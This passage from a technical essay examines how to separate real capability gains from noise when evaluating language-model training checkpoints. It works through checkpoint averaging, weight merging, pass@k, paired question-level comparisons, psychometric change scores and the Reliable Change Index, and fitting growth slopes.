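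Adding questions reduces checkpoint noise only if the flips on different questions are independent. If a change in the weights alters how the model formats its answers, hundreds of answers may become wrong together, and adding hundreds more questions of the same kind won't help. In a comparison of benchmark sizes, *Signal and Noise* found that AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 machine-written questions, had the highest checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise. A subset of 300 questions from ARC Easy, a simpler science test, was less noisy than the full AutoBencher set.

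Averaging over checkpoints works better. If N neighbouring checkpoints have errors with variance V and an average correlation of r, the variance of their mean score is

V/N × [1 + (N − 1) × r]

In the invented run, averaging five checkpoints reduces the standard deviation from 1.5 points to 0.67 if the errors are independent, but only to 1.0 if r is 0.3. Spacing the checkpoints further apart should lower the correlation, but the average then covers a longer stretch of growth.

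A developer also needs enough checkpoints to measure the noise. *Signal and Noise* treats the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model as the true value and tests how closely smaller samples match it. On most benchmarks, the estimate from five checkpoints came within 20% of that value at most about half the time. With 20 checkpoints, it nearly always did, though this somewhat overstates the accuracy because the 20 checkpoints came from the same 30.

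This standard deviation is also a reliable measure of noise only where the curve is nearly flat. Growth of 0.3 points per interval over 30 checkpoints produces a standard deviation of 2.6 points even without noise. Combined with real noise of 1.5 points, it would give 3.0, twice the correct figure. A developer in the middle of a run should first fit a trend, then measure the scatter around it.

### Twenty runs of one recipe

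Two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance because their starting weights come from different random seeds or because they read the training documents in a different order. *Signal and Noise* trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, ten that differed only in the seed and ten that differed only in data order. It averaged each run's scores over the final checkpoints to reduce the effect of short-term swings, then took the standard deviation across the ten runs in each group. It also measured the variation over the whole of each run.

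These kinds of noise were correlated across benchmarks. A straight-line relation with the scatter of the final checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences among benchmarks in seed noise (R² = 0.82), 86% in data-order noise (R² = 0.86) and 95% in whole-run noise (R² = 0.95). The researchers therefore measure noise by the scatter of the final checkpoints, which requires no extra training.

That is reasonable for deciding which of two benchmarks is noisier, but it does not give the size of the seed noise. If the scatter between seeds were three times the scatter between checkpoints on every benchmark, R² would be no lower. A developer who used the checkpoint scatter as an error bar for comparing recipes could then have an error bar that is too small by a factor of three.

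Seed variation matters when comparing training recipes because a recipe's quality is its average result over all the seeds and data orders it could have had. If the true scores of runs of one recipe have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two recipes with one run each has a standard error of at least 1.4 points. Getting below that minimum requires more runs, however many questions, answers and checkpoints are used. The seed is not a source of error when a developer asks whether one particular run has improved since last week, because any advantage from a lucky seed is part of that model's capability and benefits its users.

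Wang makes a related objection to using seed variation as the standard for statistical significance. An unlucky seed could make training fail completely, and the failed model would really be worse, however much seeds vary. Wang compared pairs of runs that differed only in their training seed. If the runs were equally good, about 5% of pairs should differ by more than the usual significance threshold. The share was higher on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and lower on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage. Changing the seed therefore produced models that really differed on Natural Questions but not detectably on HellaSwag.

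### What the signal-to-noise ratio measures

*Signal and Noise* defines a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio as its signal divided by its noise. The signal is the gap between the best and worst model scores in a group, divided by the group's mean score. The noise is the standard deviation of a model's scores across its final checkpoints, also divided by the mean.

The researchers tested whether the signal-to-noise ratio predicts which benchmarks are useful for choosing training data. They used models of several sizes trained on each of 25 collections of training text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better 1-billion-parameter models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did. Across benchmarks, decision accuracy correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.791, while signal alone and noise alone predicted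 it poorly.

The ratio has the wrong numerator for tracking a single run. It uses the spread between models as its signal, which makes it similar to between-model reliability. If models trained on different text ended up 30 points apart on a benchmark with 1.5 points of noise, the ratio would be 20, even if each model had stopped improving a tenth of the way through training. The invented run gains 3 points over ten intervals, which is only twice that noise. For a developer following one run, the right numerator is the expected gain over the planned stretch of training.

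Like a reliability coefficient, the ratio depends on which models are in the group. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the ratio fell from 8.7 among models of about 1.5 billion parameters to 1.95 among those of about 32 billion. On MATH500 it rose from 0.9 at 1.5 billion to 4.5 at 7 billion.

One way the paper reduces noise without extra tests is to measure how much probability a model gives to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, instead of marking its answer right or wrong. This measure reflects small gains in probability that accuracy misses because the answer is still marked wrong. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks. However, the measure doesn't require the model to solve anything, so a model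 can give the reference solution a higher probability and still fail to write a working program.

### Merging the weights of recent checkpoints

*MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) combines two ways to reduce noise in checkpoint scores. It first averages the weights of the last few checkpoints into a merged model, which developers use only for testing while training continues from the latest checkpoint. It then scores the merged model with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct.

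To measure steadiness, they used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores:

tau = 2 × (share of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scores higher) − 1

Tau is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one, and near 0 if the scores fluctuate at random. The table gives the average tau over four tests of mathematics and programming, for models of three sizes.

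| Model size | Single checkpoint, one attempt | Five checkpoints merged | pass@16 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.635 | 0.786 | 0.71 (printed as 0.562) | 0.799 |
| 4 billion | 0.640 | 0.705 | 0.714 | 0.779 |
| 8 billion | 0.652 | 0.733 | 0.722 | 0.808 |

The printed average of 0.562 for the smallest model with pass@16 alone is almost certainly a misprint, because the four results behind it average 0.71. The printed figure would mean that pass@16 made the model's curve less steady. Tau did fall in two cases for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 0.801 to 0.660 on GSM8K with pass@16 alone and from 0.663 to 0.617 on the MATH benchmark with the full method.

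In a separate comparison on 14 benchmarks, merging four checkpoints raised tau on all but MMLU, where it fell from 0.248 to 0.200. On RACE, a reading test, tau rose from 0.237 to 0.745. Merging more checkpoints did not always help. On CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test, merging 12 checkpoints instead of four lowered tau from 0.700 to 0.254.

Most of these individual changes are uncertain. For the smallest model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, tau rose from 0.133 to 0.492 with the full method, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (−0.31 to 0.57 and 0.00 to 0.89). The consistent gains across benchmarks and model sizes are better evidence than any single gain, and the small loss on MMLU may be due to chance.

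Merging seems to make curves steadier, but the merged model differs from the model in training. Nishida and colleagues argue that when checkpoints are close together, a model with their averaged weights should score about the average of their scores. But in their own results, merging raised the 13-billion-parameter model's overall score from 0.477 to as much as 0.483 in some settings, while the standard deviation fell from 0.006 to 0.004. Wang and colleagues report that a merged model can outscore every checkpoint that went into it, and they compare the effect to lowering the learning rate at the end of a run.

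On that account, a merged curve estimates how good the model would be if the developer finished training now. This is useful because mid-run checkpoints understate that potential, but it is a different true score from the checkpoint's own, and its slope is different too. Suppose merging adds 3 points at the start of a stretch of 20 intervals and 1 point at the end, because the learning rate has fallen. The merged curve's slope is then 0.1 points per interval lower than that of the run's own curve, a difference equal to a third of the slope in the invented run.

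The alternative is to average the scores of the separate checkpoints. Wang and colleagues object that this average lags behind a fast-improving model because it includes old, lower scores. An average of five scores describes the model as it was two intervals earlier, which makes it 0.6 points too low in the invented run. But the lag is constant if growth is steady, so it shifts the line without changing the slope. A merged model also contains old weights, and by the argument of Nishida and colleagues it should lag just as much, apart from whatever merging adds.

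Merging checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise and requires only one test, but the response-sampling noise in that test remains. Averaging five scores reduces both kinds of noise but requires five tests. With either method, neighbouring points on the smoothed curve share most of their checkpoints, so one bad checkpoint lowers several points in a row, and a run of rising points is weaker evidence of growth than it looks.

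### What pass@k adds

If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A tester estimates pass@k by drawing n answers, where n is at least k, and calculating how often a random k of them would include a correct one. Wang and colleagues present pass@k as a low-variance measure and calculate that it reduces the variance of a single attempt by a factor of n / [k² × (1 − p)^(2(k − 1))], where p is the probability that a single answer is correct.

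Most of the apparent benefit beyond n comes from a change of scale. The delta method approximates the pass@k curve near a given p by a straight line with slope k × (1 − p)^(k − 1). Converting p to pass@k therefore multiplies both a small rise in p and the error in its estimate by this slope. The table shows the effect for two questions, each with 64 answers and a true rise of 0.02 in the success rate.

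| | Hard question | Easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before and after | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.60, 0.62 |
| Standard error of the success rate | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| Rise in pass@4 | 0.056 | 0.005 |
| Standard error of pass@4 | 0.109 | 0.016 |

For the easier question, the standard error falls from 0.061 to 0.016, but the rise that the developer wants to detect also shrinks, from 0.020 to 0.005, so it is still about a third of a standard error. For the hard question, both the rise and the error nearly triple. For any single question, the improvement over one attempt comes from drawing 64 answers, and a plain average of those answers gives the same improvement.

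Extra answers cannot explain everything that Wang and colleagues found, because in one experiment they computed several measures from the same 16 answers per question.

| Measure | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau with pass@1 (plain average of 16 answers) | 0.498 | 0.415 | 0.514 | 0.724 |
| Tau with pass@4 | 0.554 | 0.466 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Tau with pass@16 | 0.719 | 0.500 | 0.578 | 0.809 |

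Pass@16 gave the steadiest curve on all four tests. The delta method can't explain this result, because when k equals n the estimate for each question can only be 0 or 1. A likely explanation is that pass@k changes how much each question counts. In the example above, a small gain on the hard question counts 11 times as much in pass@4 as the same gain on the easier one. If these models were improving mostly on questions they rarely solved, pass@16 would have shown more of that growth. It would show less on a probe where models improve mostly on questions they already solve about half the time, since a model that succeeds half the time already has a pass@16 above 0.999.

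Pass@k is unsuitable for multiple-choice tests because a model can pass by guessing. Four random guesses among four options include the right one 68% of the time. On CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, tau fell from 0.500 with pass@1 to 0.304 with pass@4, and Wang and colleagues recommend pass@k only for tasks with open-ended answers. The method is also expensive, since 16 attempts cost 11.5 times as much as one with the prices and text lengths in their cost formula.

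Their other evidence for pass@k comes from ranking different models. They trained 12 small models, fine-tuned them all in the same way, and counted how many pairs switched order in the ranking after fine-tuning. Half the pairs switched when the scores before fine-tuning were based on a single answer per question, which is no better than chance. With pass@16, 23% switched. This suggests that pass@16 measures something that carries over to the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show that pass@16 tracks growth within one run more precisely.

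### Smooth curves as a stand-in for reliability

Measuring each source of noise takes work, and many developers instead judge a probe by the shape of its score curve. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) used three criteria of this kind to choose Portuguese tests for their own models. They ran nine existing benchmarks on SmolLM3 checkpoints and calculated the average change between consecutive checkpoints, the mean score divided by its standard deviation, and the rank correlation between score and training step.

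The criteria disagreed badly. FAQUAD NLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question, had the best ratio of mean to standard deviation, at 12.2, but its correlation with training was only 0.03. ENEM, based on Brazil's university entrance exam, had the highest correlation, 0.88, but a ratio of only 4.5. The standard deviation was calculated across the whole run, so a model's improvement on a test increases it and counts against that test in the ratio.

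Total variation adds up the sizes of all the changes between neighbouring checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues average these sizes without any correction, so even a noise-free run that gains 0.3 points per interval gets an instability of 0.3. *Signal and Noise* fixes this by subtracting the net gain first, but its measure has the drawback of treating every fall as noise. The rises cancel in the subtraction, so the result is exactly twice the sum of all the falls, divided by the number of intervals.

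Kendall's tau rests on the same assumption that capability only rises. Suppose a model gains a skill and then loses it, and a probe without any error gives six successive checkpoints scores of 40, 44, 48, 46, 42 and 38. The probe's tau would be −0.2. A cruder probe that missed the loss and gave scores of 40, 41, 42, 43, 44 and 45 would get the maximum tau of 1. Models do lose skills during training; the smallest Pythia model, for example, lost part of its copying mechanism. A developer who selects probes for steady curves will tend to discard the ones that could reveal such losses.

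A fall in score is better evidence against a probe when it is too large to be explained by response sampling. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, apply this idea to individual questions, comparing models of different strength instead of checkpoints. They collected 20 answers to each question from each of six models, which they ranked by overall performance on the benchmark. For each question, they fitted success rates that never fall as the models get stronger, then tested whether the actual answers departed from that fit by more than response sampling would explain.

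With models from the Qwen3 family, the test flagged 8% of the questions in MATH and 56% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some flagged questions had faulty wording or scoring, but a flag means only that a question is worth checking. The rate also depends on the models. For GSM8K, it was 4% with the Qwen2.5 family and 28% with a mixture of families, perhaps because models from different families have different strengths.

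The same caution applies when a score falls during training. Sampling more answers from the same checkpoint will show whether the fall was chance variation in the answers, and testing the next few checkpoints will show whether it lasts. If the fall remains in both cases, the model has really become worse at these questions.

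## Telling a real difference between two checkpoints from noise

Suppose two checkpoints from the same run answer the same 500 questions. The later checkpoint gets 40 questions right that the earlier one got wrong, and gets 25 wrong that the earlier one got right. The other 435 results are the same. The score has risen by 15 questions, or 3.0 percentage points, and the developer wants to know whether the model has improved.

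### Comparing answers question by question

Each question contributes a difference of +1, −1 or 0. If a is the share of questions that are newly right and b the share that are newly wrong, Wang gives the variance of these differences as

a + b − (a − b)²

When a is 0.08 and b is 0.05, the variance is 0.129, and the standard error of the gain is √(0.129/500), or 1.6 points. The gain is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. A 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to just above 6 points.

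A developer who had only the two overall scores would have to treat them as independent. At 50% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points and the difference has one of 3.2, so the same gain would be less than one standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, because it costs nothing extra. It works because the two checkpoints mostly find the same questions easy and the same questions hard:

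paired variance = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both sets of answers have the same variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a proportion equal to their correlation. The correlation in this example is 0.74. (Miller's own worked example has a correlation of 0.5, which halves the variance; the paper gives the reduction as a third, an arithmetical slip.)

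The sign test, which uses only the 65 questions that changed, gives nearly the same result. If each question were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 would occur about 8% of the time.

Pairing helps most when combined with repeated answers to each question. For HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, Wang estimates that two typical models at about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Either pairing or averaging many answers per question lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. Miller advises averaging the answers within each question before calculating the standard error, because answers to the same question are not independent.

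The example is also optimistic in assuming only 65 changed answers. Wang finds that on most benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is about as large as that of a single model's score, which would be 2.2 points here. That corresponds to about 125 changed answers, and under Wang's statistical model, two runs of the same checkpoint would differ on about as many. A developer can check this directly by running the probe twice on one checkpoint. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. If the two runs differ on 60 questions, then 65 changed answers between two checkpoints are weak evidence that the model has changed at all.

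Related questions can make the paired standard error too small. When several questions refer to the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which treats each group of questions as the independent unit. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of one model's score was three times the ordinary one. Understated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites an estimate by Solomon Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

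Even a correct paired standard error leaves out checkpoint noise that moves many questions together, because the variability of these shared swings can't be estimated from the question-by-question differences between two checkpoints. If the swings have a standard deviation of 1 point at each checkpoint, the standard error of the gain rises from 1.6 to 2.1 points. A developer who is only choosing between the two saved files can use the 1.6-point figure.

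Neighbouring checkpoints are much harder to tell apart. If 13% of answers change, as in the example, a probe needs about 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points. The invented run gains only 0.3 points per interval, which would take about 113,000 questions to detect, even without checkpoint noise. So developers usually do better by fitting a slope through many checkpoints.

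### The old objection to difference scores

Psychologists long distrusted differences between two scores for another reason, which concerns reliability. Suppose a laboratory tests many runs at two checkpoints. If the scores vary equally across runs on both occasions, the reliability of the gain is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of the test on each occasion and c is the correlation between the occasions. With r at 0.95 and c at 0.90, the result is 0.50. If the scores have a variance of 100 on each occasion, 5 of it is error. Subtracting one score from the other leaves a variance of only 20, because most of the differences among runs are the same on both occasions and cancel. The errors do not cancel, and they contribute 10 of the remaining 20. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* notes that the trouble arises when c is high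 relative to r, which is what a well-made test of a stable ability tends to produce.

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that gain scores are "rarely useful", however researchers adjust them. They objected that a raw gain depends on the errors in both scores, so people who scored low at first through bad luck appear to have gained the most. They also argued that many studies don't need individual gains. A researcher only has to compare a group's two means to find out whether it has changed on average.

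They did allow for something close to the paired comparison, calling two scores "linked" when a person obtained both under the same conditions, such as with the same test form. Those conditions tend to cause similar errors in both scores, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than one between scores from separate forms. Reusing a probe's questions links two checkpoints' scores in the same way.

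In a 1983 reply, David Rogosa and John Willett disputed the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable, according to Willett's summary in Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed gains that comes from true differences in gain among individuals, so it is low when everyone improves by about the same amount. In the invented example, the true gains over ten intervals average 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point across runs. The errors in the two scores have a combined variance of 4.5, so the reliability is 1 / (1 + 4.5), or 0.18. If every run truly gained exactly 3 points, the reliability would be zero, although each gain would be measured just as precisely.

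The formula also assumes that scores are equally spread out at both checkpoints. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, point out that this common textbook assumption makes difference scores look least reliable. If the runs' scores are twice as spread out at the second checkpoint as at the first, while r and c stay at 0.95 and 0.90, the general formula gives a reliability of 0.82 instead of 0.50. Training runs could well behave like this, since most models score near chance at the start and separate later. Standardising the scores at each checkpoint forces the spreads to be equal, which lowers the reliability again.

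Gu, Emons and Sijtsma (2018), in *Review of Issues About Classical Change Scores*, attribute the persistent distrust of change scores to a confusion between change within a person and differences between people in how much they change. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* also accepts that difference scores can be reliable when the test is reliable and true changes vary enough. The objection therefore applies more narrowly than Cronbach and Furby's conclusion suggests. A laboratory needs reliable differences to rank runs by how much they gained, and 0.18 is far too low for that, but a developer checking whether one run has improved needs a small standard error.

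### Powerful tests with zero reliability

Overall and Woodward (1975) argued in *Unreliability of difference scores* that, paradoxically, a test of average change can be most powerful when the reliability of the differences is zero. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 runs and measures each one's gain over ten intervals. If true gains vary as in the invented example, the average gain of 3 points has a standard error of √(5.5/20), or 0.52, and is 5.7 standard errors above zero. If every run has the same true gain, reliability falls from 0.18 to zero, but the standard error also falls, to √(4.5/20), or 0.47. The average is then 6.3 standard errors above zero, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

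*Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (Zimmerman, Williams and Zumbo, 1993) confirms by explicit calculation that power depends on the total variance, not on the share of it that is true. Reducing measurement error raises both power and reliability. Reducing the variation in true differences also raises power, but it lowers reliability.

Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, objected that the statistical model behind the paradox rarely suits psychological data, because people seldom all respond to a treatment by the same amount. Runs of one recipe that differ only in their random seed may change by more similar amounts, and a laboratory with several such runs can check whether they do. The paradox is no help in judging a single run, because the power with 20 runs comes from averaging.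 One run's gain of 3 points over ten intervals still has a standard error of 2.1.

### The Reliable Change Index

Clinical psychologists face the single-run problem with every patient. When a patient's score on a symptom questionnaire falls during therapy, the therapist wants to know whether the fall is larger than measurement error would explain. To answer this, the Reliable Change Index divides the change by its standard error. *The Reliability-Weighted Measure of Individual Change as an Indicator of Reliable Change* (Maassen, 1998) traces the rule to a 1962 statistics textbook. Neil Jacobson and colleagues proposed a version for psychotherapy in 1984 that used the wrong standard error, and the later correction amounted to the textbook rule.

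*The Efficacy of a Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for War-Affected Young Migrants*, a trial in Australia, published the numbers for a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress. Its scores had a standard deviation of 11.37 before treatment and a reliability of 0.80. The calculation has three steps:

standard error of one score = 11.37 × √(1 − 0.80) = 5.09

standard error of a difference = √2 × 5.09 = 7.19

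smallest reliable change = 1.96 × 7.19 = 14.1 points

The average score before treatment was 20.7, so a typical participant had to improve by about two thirds to count as reliably changed. If a patient's true score has not changed, an index beyond 1.96 in either direction should occur 5% of the time. An index within those limits means only that the change could be noise, not that the patient stayed the same.

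The calculation uses the questionnaire's ordinary reliability, so it works even when difference scores have low reliability. In the invented example, a between-model reliability of 0.98 and an observed standard deviation of 10.1 points again give a standard error of 1.5 points. Two checkpoints must therefore differ by at least 4.2 points to be distinguishable from noise, and the run takes about 14 intervals to change that much.

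Maassen notes that the rule assumes measurement errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for every person. If some people's scores vary more by chance than others', a single standard error is too small for them, and the rule classifies too many of their changes as reliable.

### Reliable change in 2,000 questions

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to language models, with questions in place of patients. The study compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The 2,000 questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, and were split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. A question's score was the share of correct answers, and its change was the difference in that score between the two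 versions.

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 37.0% to 38.6% | 44.9% to 47.7% |
| Standard error of a question's change | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Smallest reliable change | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Questions that reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions that reliably got worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| Questions with no reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

Over half the questions in each pair were always right or always wrong in both versions, and Cacioli also reports results without these questions. Of the 652 questions left for Qwen, 47% improved, 39% got worse and 14% showed no reliable change. Cacioli concludes that much larger gains and losses on individual questions cancel out, leaving a small rise in average accuracy.

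The study also compared the index with the usual practice of taking one greedy answer, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. For Llama, 329 questions switched between right and wrong under greedy answering, and the index classified 83 of them as unchanged. The paper describes these 83 as 25% of unchanged questions, but they are 25% of the switched questions and about 5% of the 1,572 that the index classified as unchanged. Of the 425 questions that the index classified as changed, 179 (42%) did not switch under greedy answering. The comparison assumes that the index's classifications are correct.

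### Where the index flags too much

If a model gets a question right half the time, the question's score from ten answers has a standard error of √(0.25/10), or 0.16. The difference between two versions' scores on that question has a standard error of 0.22. Cacioli's single standard error for all the Llama questions was 0.085, because many questions were always right or always wrong, which lowered the average. Maassen's assumption rules out this situation.

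Scores from ten answers change in steps of 0.1, so with the published thresholds the index flags any change of 0.2 or more. The table shows how often a question's score would change by at least 0.2, or at least 0.3, if its true success rate were the same in both versions.

| True success rate in both versions | Change of 0.2 or more | Change of 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 24% | 6% |
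| 0.30 | 46% | 22% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 26% |

The index should flag about 5% of unchanged questions. For those that a model gets right half the time, it flags 50%.

The column for 0.3 matters because the paper's Llama counts are inconsistent. On the full set of 2,000 questions, 426 (21.3%) changed. But among the 952 left after the exclusions, 321 improved and 270 got worse, a total of 591, and a subset can't contain more changed questions than the full set. Both Qwen counts are 560.

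Two different thresholds would explain the mismatch. The published standard error for Llama 3 implies that question scores had a standard deviation of about 0.35. But Llama always answered 524 of the 2,000 questions correctly and 906 incorrectly, so the standard deviation across the full set must be at least 0.41. The published figure therefore seems to combine the subset's smaller standard deviation with the full set's reliability, which understates the error. With the larger standard deviation, the paper's other figures give a threshold of about 0.21, so a Llama question would need to change by three answers out of ten. For Qwen, both calculations put the threshold between 0.1 and 0.2, so the count stays the same.

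Cacioli tested the counts against chance by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times to find a limit that chance would rarely exceed. For Llama, the 321 improvements and 270 losses both exceeded the limit of 229. For Qwen, the 306 improvements exceeded the limit of 299, but the 254 losses did not. These limits are almost exactly what one would get by flipping a coin for the direction of each changed question, with 426 changed questions for Llama and 560 for Qwen. Swapping two versions' labels turns a gain into a loss of the same size, so the test appears to check whether gains and losses are unbalanced. It cannot show whether more questions changed than noise would produce. If the counts were consistent, gains and losses could not both exceed the limit, because the limit is more than half of their total. With the full-set counts of about 220 and 206, neither exceeds the limit for Llama.

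The percentages of changed questions are not trustworthy, but there is still good evidence that many questions really changed, with large movements in both directions. Among the 426 Llama questions, the median change was 0.5, so at least 213 moved by five answers or more. Even if all 952 questions in the subset had a true success rate of 0.5 in both versions, only about 39 would move that far by chance.

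### Regression to the mean

When a score is extreme partly by luck, the next score tends to be closer to the average, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (Lord, 1962) illustrates this regression effect with people's weights. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 on a question will get two or fewer of ten answers right about 5% of the time. After such a low score, it will on average get five of the next ten right and appear to gain at least 0.3, even though it hasn't changed.

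Cacioli grouped the questions by their score in the older version. Of the 454 Llama questions that started at 0.2 or below, 163 improved and none got worse. Of the 187 that started at 0.8 or above, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli attributes this pattern to regression to the mean and to the limited room for scores to fall near the floor or rise near the ceiling. If a reliable change required a change of three answers, a question starting at 0.2 could not have got reliably worse.

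Cacioli argues that regression to the mean doesn't explain all the changes, because it should affect every subject alike. Llama got worse at physics and better elsewhere, while Qwen got worse at law. But regression depends on starting scores, so if one subject had more questions near the ceiling in the older version, regression alone would produce more losses there. The subject differences were also modest, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.12 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. A better test would compare subjects using only questions with similar starting scores.

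A developer can avoid much of the problem by using five of the older version's ten answers to each question to classify it as easy or hard, and the other five as the baseline for measuring change. Good luck in the first five then doesn't affect the baseline.

Scores for whole checkpoints also regress toward the trend. Suppose the invented run scores 3 points below its trend at one checkpoint, and the developer responds by changing the mixture of training text. Even if the new mixture makes no difference, the next score will on average be 3.3 points higher, with 3 points from the return to trend and 0.3 from growth. A developer who intervenes only after bad scores will therefore see most interventions seem to work. Retesting the checkpoint before intervening guards only against the part of the dip that comes from response sampling.

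### Counting correct answers instead of assuming one error

Cacioli acknowledges that a beta-binomial or hierarchical model would handle the unequal errors better, and presents the index as a simpler approximation. Cacioli flagged even more questions when using a separate error for each level of difficulty, and takes this as a sign that the single error is conservative. That is hard to reconcile with the binomial calculation, in which questions of medium difficulty have far more error than average.

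The simplest improvement is to compare the two counts of correct answers with a test designed for counts, such as Fisher's exact test. With ten answers per question, a rise from 3 correct to 7 is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.18), but a rise from 2 to 8 is (p = 0.02), as is a rise from 0 to 5. The count must therefore change by five or six to be significant, whereas the index requires a change of only two or three. A developer who tests 2,000 questions separately at the 5% level should also expect some false alarms, and would need a stricter threshold to trust any particular flag.

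A hierarchical model estimates all the questions together. It assumes that their true success rates follow a common distribution, learns its shape from the data, and uses it to adjust each question's score. If the distribution is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the adjusted success rate after x correct answers out of n is

(x + a) / (n + a + b)

Wang's model gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 for an average accuracy of 40%. With these values, a question with no correct answers out of ten has an adjusted rate of 0.04, and one with ten correct has 0.95. This adjustment allows for regression to the mean. To then compare versions, the model also needs a distribution for how much the rates change, so that it can estimate from the data whether most stay the same.

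Psychologists have tried a similar adjustment with the Reliable Change Index. A 1993 variant pulls each patient's change towards the group's average change, but keeps the standard error of the unadjusted change. Maassen shows that this can produce absurd results. If the reliability of the differences is below 0.5 and the group improved by three times the smallest reliable change, a patient who became reliably worse by the ordinary rule can count as reliably improved. Anyone using a hierarchical model has to report the uncertainty of the adjusted estimates, and should not call a question reliably changed if its own data barely affect its estimate.

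A developer can estimate how much a model has changed overall without classifying individual questions. The developer squares the change in each question's observed success rate and averages the results, which include both real change and response-sampling noise. The size of the noise can be estimated from the repeated answers. For a question with a success rate of 0.5 in both versions and ten answers from each, noise adds 0.05 to the squared change on average. Subtracting the average noise across questions leaves an estimate of real change that doesn't depend on a threshold.

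## Estimating the growth slope of one training run

The slope of a line fitted through the scores from many checkpoints estimates the run's growth slope. Because the fit uses every score, it can reveal growth too slow to detect between two neighbouring checkpoints.

### A line through the scores

Ordinary least squares picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the scores and the line as small as possible. If t is the time of a checkpoint, counted here in intervals, then

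slope = sum of (t − mean t) × (score − mean score) / sum of (t − mean t)²

standard error of the slope = residual standard deviation / √[sum of (t − mean t)²]

The residual standard deviation measures how widely the scores scatter around the fitted line. To calculate it, the developer adds up the squared residuals, divides by the number of checkpoints minus two, and takes the square root.

Ten evenly spaced checkpoints lie between 0.5 and 4.5 intervals from their mean time, and the squares of these distances add up to 82.5. With a scatter of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5/√82.5, or 0.165 points per interval. If the estimated slope equals the true 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.62. It includes zero, so the developer can't rule out that the run has stopped improving. Because the developer has to estimate the scatter from the same ten scores, the real interval is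 wider, from −0.08 to 0.68.

If the developer adds a checkpoint halfway between each neighboring pair, making 19 over the same stretch of training, the standard error falls to 0.126. If the developer instead keeps the original spacing and waits until there are 20 checkpoints, which takes about twice as much training, it falls to 0.058. The longer run helps more because it adds checkpoints far from the middle of the series, which constrain the slope more than those near the middle. In general, doubling the density divides the standard error by about 1.4, while doubling the duration at the same density divides it by about 2.8.

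A developer can use this to plan how many checkpoints to test and how to space them. The invented run needs 14 checkpoints for at least an 80% chance of showing a slope significantly above zero, and 22 to estimate the slope to within 0.1 points per interval, the size of a typical difference between runs. Testing ten checkpoints, five in the first interval of the original stretch and five in the last, gives a standard error of 0.118, slightly lower than testing 19 spread evenly. But this design can't show whether growth was steady in between, and it relies on closely spaced checkpoints having unrelated errors.

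### How long schools have to wait

Education researchers have used the same formula to work out how many weeks of testing a teacher needs. Christ (2006), in *Short-term estimates of growth using curriculum-based measurement of oral reading fluency*, calculated the standard error of a pupil's slope for 2 to 15 weeks of testing and for nine amounts of scatter, from 2 to 18 words per minute. A realistic value lies near the middle of that range, because Christ and Silberglitt, in *Estimates of the standard error of measurement for curriculum-based measures*, found a median standard error of 10 words for a single test in 63,207 reading tests from 8,200 pupils.

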